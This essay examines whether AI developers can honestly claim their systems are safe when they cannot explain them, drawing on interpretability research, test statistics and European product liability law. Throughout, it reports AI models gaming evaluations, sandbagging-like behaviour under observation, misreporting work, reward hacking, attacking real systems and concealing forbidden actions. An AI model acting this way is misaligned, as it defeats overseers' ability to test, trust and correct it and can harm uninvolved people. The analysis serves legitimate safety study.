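# Can AI developers honestly claim their systems are safe when they cannot fully explain them?

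## What developers claim and what they cannot explain

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make safety claims to customers, investors, regulators and the public. A safety claim is any statement by a developer that its system is safe, low-risk, tested or protected against some harm. Developers who make these claims also say that they do not fully understand how their systems work. European and American law has long had rules for sellers whose products hurt people and for speakers who claim more than they know, and these developers may be liable under either set of rules.

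Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published both claims about safety and statements about the limits of its understanding. The company says on its *Alignment* page that it works to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems", and its researchers write that they "test to ensure our models remain honest and harmless" across a broad range of circumstances. The company also wrote of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally" on the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, publish their work. In its October 2026 prospectus, it warned investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

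These statements appear consistent. A company can aim for interpretable systems without yet having them, and it can test a system that it cannot explain. But a reader may take a phrase like "test to ensure" as either a description of the company's purpose or a promise about the result. The evidence supporting such a promise is mostly test results.

### Written software and trained models

Ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer. If a banking program charges a fee twice, someone can look for the lines responsible, correct them and explain why the correction works. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasted this with generative AI in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that a character in a video game speaks a line because a person programmed it in, but that when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody can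 say precisely why it chooses one word over another or why it occasionally makes a mistake.

Developers cannot fully explain a large language model because nobody writes it line by line, as programmers write ordinary software. Its developers choose an architecture (the general layout of the calculation), training data and a learning procedure. The model starts as billions of more or less random numbers. The procedure compares the model's prediction of the next word in a stretch of text with the actual next word, then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the numbers together encode grammar, medical facts and much else. Further training strengthens the kinds of answer the developer wants. Nobody decides what any particular number is for. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, the light and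 the trellis, which determine roughly where the plant will grow but not its exact shape.

An opaque system is an AI system whose behaviour people can observe and measure but whose internal workings nobody can fully explain. Its developer has every number in the model and can record every step of a calculation, so the opacity is not due to secrecy, but the developer still cannot tell what the steps amount to. In a 2021 paper quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Elhage and colleagues compared working this out to recovering readable source code from a program's compiled machine code. They also observed that creators and users continue to discover capabilities in a large model, including harmful ones, years after its training.

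### Observing, predicting and explaining

Observing what a thing does, predicting what it will do next and explaining how it does it are different achievements. Doctors saw that aspirin relieved pain and fever, and from that experience they could predict fairly well what it would do for the next adult with a headache. They prescribed it for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, that it blocks the body's production of substances called prostaglandins. The explanation still had gaps, and neither it nor decades of use had revealed one of the drug's dangers. In the 1980s American health authorities began warning parents not to give aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox, because researchers had linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness.

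Observing a language model's behaviour, predicting it and explaining it are likewise separate achievements. Someone who puts a few thousand questions to a medical chatbot and reads the answers has observed its behaviour. To predict the next answer, that person has to assume that the next question is relevantly like the earlier ones. With an explanation, the tester would know which differences between questions matter. testingthewaters distinguishes two things that researchers hoped to get from such explanations: an account of why a known bad behaviour occurs, and advance warning of bad behaviours that nobody has yet seen.

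Mechanistic understanding means knowing which internal processes produce a system's behaviour, well enough to predict that behaviour in new situations. A plausible explanation of one bad answer after the event does not meet this demanding standard. It is the standard that matters for safety claims, however, because the worry is usually about how a system will respond to questions that nobody thought to test. Amodei argued that because developers do not understand their models' internal mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviours they never intended, and so they struggle to rule them out.

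### Where interpretability stands

Amodei's essay is now useful mainly as a record of how far the field had come by early 2025. Researchers had begun with models that classify images, where they found individual neurons (small units of calculation inside the network) that responded to recognisable things. One detected cars, partly by detecting wheels underneath. Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. To separate these concepts, researchers trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that matched cleaner concepts. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these combinations, called "features", in one medium-sized commercial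 model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

Researchers could also trace some chains of features, called circuits. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Dallas, which activated one for Texas. The Texas feature and one for "capital" then activated Austin. This circuit gives a mechanistic explanation of how the model answers one kind of question. Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected there to be millions. In a more practical exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. A number of them succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei bet strongly that a dependable "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, and said Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most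 model problems" by 2027.

The large laboratories have since moved towards detecting problems in models, a more modest aim than explaining them. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what Smith and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. This means choosing problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on a long-term programme aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, and that it now gives more of its effort to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

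Lindsey's reasons matter to anyone who relies on outward checks. Developers have followed a model's working partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions ruled out, and Anthropic needs to find out why. The need to examine what happens inside models has therefore grown while the team has moved away from trying to explain it completely.

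*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that gives a partial view of what happens inside a model. The researchers trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns the model's internal activity at a given moment into a passage of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that passage alone. If the rebuilding succeeds, the passage must have carried much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases of unspoken evaluation awareness, in which the model recognized that it might be under test but did not say so. The researchers acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards a passage for describing the activity faithfully, and they checked their findings by other methods. The tool gives investigators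 leads, and a developer who called its output an explanation of the model would be overstating it.

Some researchers think the pessimism has gone too far. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, offers the working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights are public, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the units counted have one main job and that only 2 to 4% are hard to understand. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable.

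The essay had a mixed reception. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. The figures of 90% and 0.01% probably differ so widely because they measure different things. A researcher can know what nearly every neuron does without knowing how millions of them combine to produce a piece of advice, and Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question. testingthewaters adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the results apply to commercial models whose designs are not public.

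OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes an attempt to build simpler networks, in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of the usual thousands. For simple behaviours, the researchers found small circuits that they could understand and that were enough to produce the behaviour. They hope to scale this up. But on the evidence available in December 2026, a company that sells a product built on a leading model cannot truthfully say that it understands the product mechanistically.

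### A fictional medical assistant

Suppose that a company sells a medical-advice assistant built on such a model. It makes three statements about the product:

- **Statement A:** "Our assistant is safe."
- **Statement B:** "Reviewers found no dangerous advice in 3,000 representative test conversations."
- **Statement C:** "We believe the risk of serious harm is low."

Later, a user with chest pain asks the assistant a question in unusual words. The assistant tells the user to wait, and the user does, suffering an injury that prompt treatment would have prevented. The company's engineers can read the conversation, and they may find that a plainer wording of the same question gets the right advice. But they cannot say which internal processes led from the original wording to the advice to wait.

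Statement B reports whether reviewers found dangerous advice in the test conversations, so the accident does not make it false. Calling those conversations "representative" is a separate claim about how they compare with real ones. Statement C is a prediction stated as a belief. The company may be wrong about the risk, or it may not hold the belief at all, which is a different failing. Taken literally, Statement A covers every question that anyone might type, including the one about chest pain, and no test of 3,000 conversations could support that. The company's lawyers will presumably argue that nobody takes the statement literally.

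### Three bodies of law

In a product liability case, the central question is whether the product was defective. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and in the European Union the injured person does not have to prove that the producer was careless. The new EU Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Under the new directive, any individual who suffers a listed kind of harm may claim, even if they did not buy the product, but a business cannot claim for its own losses. In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. An injured person who bought nothing may sue there too, though courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The user with chest pain would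 have to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and could do so without having read A, B or C.

Warranty law concerns whether the buyer got what the seller promised. An express warranty is a statement of fact or promise about a product that becomes part of the deal. An implied warranty is a promise of quality that the law adds to a sale unless the seller validly excludes it. If the product falls short, the seller has generally broken the promise even if they sincerely believed it. The buyer may sue, but American states differ on how far members of the buyer's household, or other people the product injures, may sue as well. If an employer had bought the assistant for its staff, an injured employee might therefore find a warranty claim harder to bring than a product liability claim.

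Misrepresentation is a false or misleading statement that leads someone to act and suffer loss. It may be fraudulent, negligent or innocent, depending on what the speaker knew and how much care they took. Anyone who relied on the statement may sue, within limits that vary between legal systems. This could include a user, a hospital that bought the assistant because of statement B, or an investor who bought shares. Public authorities also have powers, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against a deceptive claim before anyone is hurt. In these cases, the company's admissions that it cannot fully explain its system become evidence. A court considering statement C would want to know whether the people who made it believed the risk was low, and what information they had when they wrote it.

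## What testing can show about a system nobody can explain

A lawyer for someone injured by an AI system may well argue that the developer's test results are worth little when nobody can explain how the system works. The developer's best reply is that other industries also rely on test results to sell products they can't fully explain, and that some of those products have saved many lives.

### Medicines and driverless cars

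Doctors prescribe levetiracetam to prevent epileptic seizures. Its manufacturer states on the label that the precise mechanism is unknown, although binding to a particular brain protein may be part of it. In the United States, a company may sell a drug it cannot explain, but it must disclose this on the label. Title 21, section 201.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations (1997) required "a statement about the lack of information" for any drug whose mode of action was unknown, and the current section keeps that requirement.

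Regulators can accept this because researchers in drug trials assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, which makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. If the group taking the drug then has far fewer seizures, the drug is almost certainly the cause, and the researchers don't need a theory of how it worked.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has strong evidence from the road. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company puts the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77. By that comparison, Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%.

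To get these figures, Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from reports it must file with the federal road-safety agency. For the human rate, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate because the agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

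Waymo lists most of the limits of the comparison. The figures cover only surface streets, in cities with hardly any snow. They pool every software version the company has used, and the cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive person. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

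The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied an earlier, smaller set of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different kind of crash and a different period. Overall, the evidence that the cars crash less on these streets is very good, and collecting it did not require anyone to explain the software's decisions.

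### When conditions change

An explanation of how a system works can help predict what it will do in conditions that nobody has tested. Waymo's 82% reduction gives no reason to expect the same reduction on an icy mountain road. An engineer who knows how steel bends can calculate whether a bridge will hold a load it has never carried. Pharmacologists who know which liver enzyme breaks down a drug can sometimes warn against taking it with another drug that blocks the enzyme, even if no patient has tried the combination. Without such knowledge, they may learn of a danger only when patients fall ill, as doctors did with aspirin and Reye's syndrome.

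Drug trials also have advantages that tests of a chatbot lack. The tablet in the pharmacy contains the same substance as the tablet in the trial, and doctors prescribe it at a set dose for a defined group of patients. A chatbot accepts whatever anyone types, and its developer may replace the underlying model next month. The drug itself also does not react to being tested. Many patients feel better simply because someone is treating them, but researchers can allow for that by giving the comparison group a placebo. They have no equally simple remedy for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

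But plausible explanations can also mislead, and testing can reveal the mistake. In the 1980s American doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats often came before sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. Researchers later tested the drugs in a large randomised trial and stopped giving both in 1989 because more patients were dying on them than on the placebo.

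Developers do not need to explain how a system works to claim that it performed well under stated conditions. To extend that claim to other conditions, they need some reason to think that those conditions resemble the tested ones. Understanding the system's mechanism would give them a strong reason. Random sampling can give them a weaker one for the conditions that the sample covers, and they can calculate how strong it is.

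### The arithmetic of a clean test

In statement B, the fictional medical-advice company claims that reviewers found no dangerous advice in 3,000 representative test conversations. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in a fixed but unknown fraction p of conversations. Suppose also that the company drew its test conversations at random from the kind users really have, and that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. Each conversation is then free of dangerous advice with probability 1 − p, and all n test conversations are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n.

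If p were 1%, the chance of 3,000 clean conversations would be less than one in a trillion, so the company can safely rule that rate out. If p were one in 5,000, the company would get a clean result about 55% of the time, so it cannot rule that out at all. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate for which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

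When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.1%. If users then have 10 million conversations with the assistant, statement B is compatible with 10,000 dangerous answers. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. The "95% confidence" means that a company using this method repeatedly would set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this assistant has a 95% chance of failing less often than 0.1%. That probability would also depend on what the company had reason to believe before the tests.

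| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | one in 10 million | 1 |

The company would need about 30 million trials without a failure to support a claim that the assistant fails no more than once in 10 million conversations. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each trial would need roughly 1,250 working years. Drug regulators face the same problem. A trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one in 5,000, which is one reason regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

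Comparative claims need much less testing to support. If a telephone advice line staffed by nurses gave dangerous advice in 1% of calls, about 300 conversations without dangerous advice would be enough to show that a medical assistant did better on the same kind of call. The developer would first have to find out how often the nurses give dangerous advice. Waymo's claim is also comparative, and human drivers crash often enough for a difference to show.

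### What breaks the calculation

The formula works only if its assumptions hold, and a company testing a language model will struggle to meet them. In statement B, "representative" is the hardest condition to meet. People who write test questions tend to write clearly, whereas a frightened user may leave out the one symptom that matters. A company may also fix the failures it finds and then run the same 3,000 questions again. The second result will look good, but the company can no longer treat the questions as a random sample because it has adjusted the assistant to them.

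*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's attempt to make safety tests more like real use. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers used the counts to forecast how often each kind would occur after release. They later ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training process. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

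The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, which engineers may be able to fix. The method is much better than writing test questions by hand, but it covers only the traffic it is given. The study left out business customers, developers who build on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files, so a hospital that bought an assistant built on the same model could not assume that the forecasts applied to its patients. The researchers also set a threshold of about 0.003%, or 300 cases in 10 million, for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic.

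Failures may also come in clusters. Suppose the 3,000 test conversations consist of 300 medical questions, each in ten different wordings. If the assistant always handles all ten wordings of a question alike, the company has in effect run only 300 trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. Usually the overlap is only partial, and statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each cluster and r measures how strongly results within it agree. With ten wordings and an r of 0.5, the 3,000 conversations count as about 545 independent trials, and the bound is about 0.55%. A company that knew which differences in wording affected the model's answers could group its tests accordingly. Without mechanistic understanding, it has to estimate r from the results, which it cannot do if the tests found no failures.

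A model may also answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get five tries in a row right only about 86% of the time. The single-try figure is the right measure of how often the model errs over many questions. The repeated-try figure is closer to what a buyer wants to know when asking whether the assistant can handle chest pain, because one good answer doesn't show that it will answer well each time. A developer could mislead people by quoting the wrong figure.

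A failure rate measured on ordinary conversations does not predict what will happen when some users look for failures on purpose. A weakness that ordinary users would meet once in 10 million conversations becomes common as soon as somebody posts the wording online. In late 2025 the British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. For this kind of threat, the hours of skilled effort needed to find a bypass are a more useful measure than a failure rate.

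The bound also applies only to the version that the company tested. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rates of 11 of the 20 misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Strictly speaking, a company that updates its model has no trials of the new version. Nobody can tell by reading the altered numbers inside the model whether the update was too small to matter, so the company has to test again. Waymo evaluates each new software release separately before using it, and afterwards uses its crash statistics to check that process.

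The bound also depends on how many failures reviewers catch. If they notice only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles, and statement B becomes compatible with 20,000 failures in 10 million conversations. If reviewers catch a share s of failures, the bound is about 3/(sn). Companies need automated graders to reach large values of n, and they seldom know s precisely. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so any failure the graders could not recognise would have been missing from both the forecast and the check.

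Human reviewers can be fooled too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed cases in which an automated grader had flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, and at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's account of its work was so convincing. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported the numbers in its code and the grader was right. Rare failures are also hard to find in a company's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems. The search had missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

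### Models that recognise a test

Testing a larger sample does not correct for a system that behaves differently in tests than in use. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Investigators could eventually find the cheating software because Volkswagen's engineers had written it deliberately, but a language model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone having programmed it to.

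Evaluation awareness is now very common in at least some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, describes the British institute's testing of models before release. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. According to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026), Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to close to American levels within a few months.

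The 96% figure is easy to over-read, because a model that wonders whether it is being tested may decide that it is not, or decide that it is and carry on as usual. A developer needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction. To estimate how often the suspicion has any influence, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each transcript from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of them, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company reported almost nothing about the size or direction of the effect. The objection seems fair, since Anthropic rated the risk from the model as low, and a reader cannot tell how far to discount the tests behind that rating.

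Attempts to measure how much models change their behaviour when told they are being tested have given mixed results. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an incentive to take a forbidden shortcut, and it took the shortcut 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a line describing the exercise as a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, testing Fable 5.2 only with that line would have put its cheating rate on this task at about a fifth of the rate without it.

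*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted its performance substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. On this evidence, a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is because the model has misunderstood what the testers want.

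Bad behaviour in a test deserves attention even when the model appears to have thought that nothing was at stake, because a model that mistakes real life for a test can do real damage. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

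The most direct remedy is to compare tests with ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen was exposed. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests. Both methods depend on records of real use. The company selling a new medical assistant will have none when it first publishes statement B, unless it has run a trial with real patients or can use conversations from a similar product.

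## The development-risk defence in European law

Under the European Union's 1985 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer usually has to compensate people injured by a defective product, even if nobody was careless and careful testing found nothing wrong. The manufacturer may avoid liability through the development-risk defence, which applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

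### Thalidomide and the 1985 bargain

In 1957, a German company began selling thalidomide without prescription as a sedative. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 4,000 of their babies had malformations (Izquierdo Grau, 2024, *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*). A family suing for negligence has to show what the company should have known and done differently, but the company holds most of the evidence. After the scandal, European officials began work on a common law that would not require proof of fault. They argued that liability without fault was the only fair way to share the risks of modern technology.

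A law that imposes liability without fault must still settle whether producers are liable for dangers that nobody could have discovered. In *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), an English High Court case about infected blood, Mr Justice Burton set out how the drafters dealt with this question. The European Commission's first proposal would have made producers liable even for defects that they could not have known about. The Economic and Social Committee, which advises on European legislation, warned in 1979 that this could discourage innovation because unforeseeable risks would be expensive to insure. The Commission replied the same year that excluding these risks from liability would make the consumer "bear the risk of the unknown".

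Both arguments have some force. Insurers set premiums by estimating how often something will go wrong and how much it will cost. They can't do that for a danger nobody has thought of, so they may charge a great deal or refuse cover, and a company might then keep a useful drug off the market. But somebody has to bear the loss if the drug turns out to be harmful, and a company, unlike an injured patient, can spread it over the price of everything it sells.

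The member states compromised when they adopted *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) on 25 July 1985. Article 7(e) included the defence, but Article 15 allowed any country to leave it out of its own law. The result was slightly odd, since a directive prompted by thalidomide might excuse the maker of the next such drug. Thalidomide's own maker could have used the defence only if tests available in 1957 could not have revealed the danger.

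### The words of Article 7(e)

Under Article 7(e), a producer is not liable if it proves that "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" when the product went into circulation did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered".

Suppose a company sells a frying pan with a new coating that gives off a poisonous gas when the pan gets very hot. A cook who falls ill must first prove the illness, the defect and the link between them. To avoid liability, the company must then prove that nothing in existing scientific knowledge would have allowed anyone to discover the danger. If the evidence leaves the court undecided on this point, the company loses.

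The relevant date is when the company put that particular pan into circulation, roughly when it released the pan for sale. If chemists publish a paper about the gas in June, the company may still have a defence for a pan it released in March, even if the cook doesn't fall ill until September. It will probably have no defence for an identical pan released in July.

The company must also show that nobody could have discovered the defect. It is not enough to show that nobody could have removed it. If chemists already know about the gas but no one can make a non-stick coating without it, the defence fails. The wording contains no exception for tests that are expensive or that other manufacturers don't use.

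### Commission v United Kingdom

The United Kingdom, then a member state, changed the wording when it wrote the directive into its Consumer Protection Act 1987. Under the Act, the producer had to show that a producer of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission objected that a company could pass this test by taking the usual precautions in its industry, which would turn liability without fault back into negligence. It took the British government to the European Court of Justice, which ruled on 29 May 1997 in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95.

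The court held that the standard is objective and covers all scientific and technical knowledge, "including the most advanced level". It is not limited to the safety practices of the producer's industry or to what the producer itself knew, because the law presumes that the producer is well informed. If aircraft engineers have published a test that would have revealed the gas from the frying pan, the pan company cannot defend itself by saying that no one in the cookware business uses the test.

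However, the judges added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. They did not say exactly what "accessible" means, and left national courts to deal with difficulties in interpreting it.

The Commission nevertheless lost the case. The British Act put the burden of proof on the producer and placed no limit on the knowledge a court could consider. It also required British courts to interpret it in line with the directive, and the Commission could not cite a case in which they had failed to do so. Britain kept its wording, although the Commission obtained most of the interpretation it wanted.

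The best-known illustration of accessibility comes from Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general, who gave the judges an independent opinion before they decided the case. In a passage reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, he compared an American university researcher who publishes a study in an international English-language journal with an academic in Manchuria who publishes similar research in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. He thought it would be unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable for missing the Manchurian study.

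Tesauro was stricter about research that does circulate. He wrote that if even one scientist has warned that a product may be dangerous, the risk is no longer unforeseeable to the manufacturer, even if every other scientist disagrees. The European Court did not expressly approve this part of his opinion or the Manchurian example, but both sides in the later English blood case accepted them as the law.

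The example is now dated because, as Izquierdo Grau points out, machine translation makes it harder for a producer to plead ignorance of foreign research. Burton suggested that a better example might be unpublished research kept within a company's own laboratory. On that view, a rival's secret discovery would not count against a producer. It hardly follows that a producer may rely on the secrecy of its own findings, since it plainly had access to them, but Burton did not have to decide that point.

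### A known danger that nobody can find

The European Court did not say what happens when scientists know that some items of a product are dangerous but cannot tell which ones. The phrase "existence of the defect" in Article 7(e) could mean that this kind of defect occurs in the product generally. The defence would then end as soon as accessible knowledge revealed the problem. It could also mean the defect in the particular item that hurt the claimant, and a producer could then rely on the defence for as long as no test could identify that item.

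National courts faced this question in cases about a glass bottle and two kinds of infected blood. In 1990, a nine-year-old German girl went to fetch two bottles of mineral water from her parents' cellar. She put them on the floor to close the door, and one exploded as she was about to pick them up. Splinters entered her left eye and, despite an operation, reduced her sight to 60%.

The company that sold the water refilled about 15,000 returned bottles an hour. Workers inspected them by eye at several points, and a machine shone light through each base and neck. A pressure chamber also subjected the bottles to a third more pressure than the drink would. Experts said no system of checks could catch every hairline crack. The lower courts accepted this and dismissed the girl's claim.

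Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 1995) reversed the lower court's decision on 9 May 1995. The girl's lawyers blamed the bottle's explosion on a chip about 4 mm wide, and the judges said that a company could easily detect a chip of that size. They added that the bottle would still have been defective if the cause had been a hairline crack that no one could have found, because consumers expect bottles without such cracks, whether or not the technology exists to find them. The development-risk defence would also have failed in that case, because its purpose was to exempt risks that nobody could yet recognise, and people had long known that a tiny crack could make a bottle of fizzy water explode.

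The BGH also gave a broader reason, that the defence covers only dangers in a product's design and not faults in making individual items. The judges did not need this reason to decide the case, and Burton later disagreed with it.

The company had to compensate the girl for her financial losses under product liability law, and even perfect inspection would not have changed that. Her claim for pain and suffering came under ordinary German tort law, where the quality of the company's checks mattered, and the BGH sent that claim back for a new hearing. Some inspectors had to check four bottles a second for cracks, dirt, filling and labels, and the judges thought them very unlikely to notice a chip a few millimetres wide.

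In 1999, a Dutch court allowed the defence. A patient named Scholten had received HIV-infected blood during heart surgery and sued Sanquin, the foundation that supplied it. The donor was thought to have caught the virus too recently for a test to detect it, according to *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*, a case summary from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law.

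On 3 February 1999 the District Court of Amsterdam held that the blood was defective. Sanquin estimated the chance of infection at one in a million, but the court found that the public did not generally know of this risk and was entitled to expect blood free of HIV. Sanquin still won, under the Dutch version of Article 7(e). A newer test, which looks for the virus's genetic material, was not yet ready for screening donations, and the court concluded that nobody could have expected Sanquin to use it.

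This reasoning makes sense if the question is whether Sanquin could have found HIV in that particular donation. The court does not seem to have explained why that was the right question, even though blood services already knew that their tests could miss recent infections. Burton, who reviewed the decision, could not tell whether anyone had argued the point. He also thought the judges had confused two parts of the directive. What people may expect helps to decide whether a product is defective, but Article 7(e) is about what knowledge made it possible to discover.

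Burton had to decide the question himself in a case brought by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions in England and Wales since 1 March 1988. Specialists had known since the 1970s that transfusions could transmit a form of hepatitis that was neither hepatitis A nor hepatitis B. They thought between 1% and 3% of British donations carried it, although scientists did not identify the virus until the late 1980s. British blood centres began routine screening only in September 1991. The first test detected about 90% of donations infected with the most common strain but only about 30% of those infected with other strains, so screening would still have missed some infected blood.

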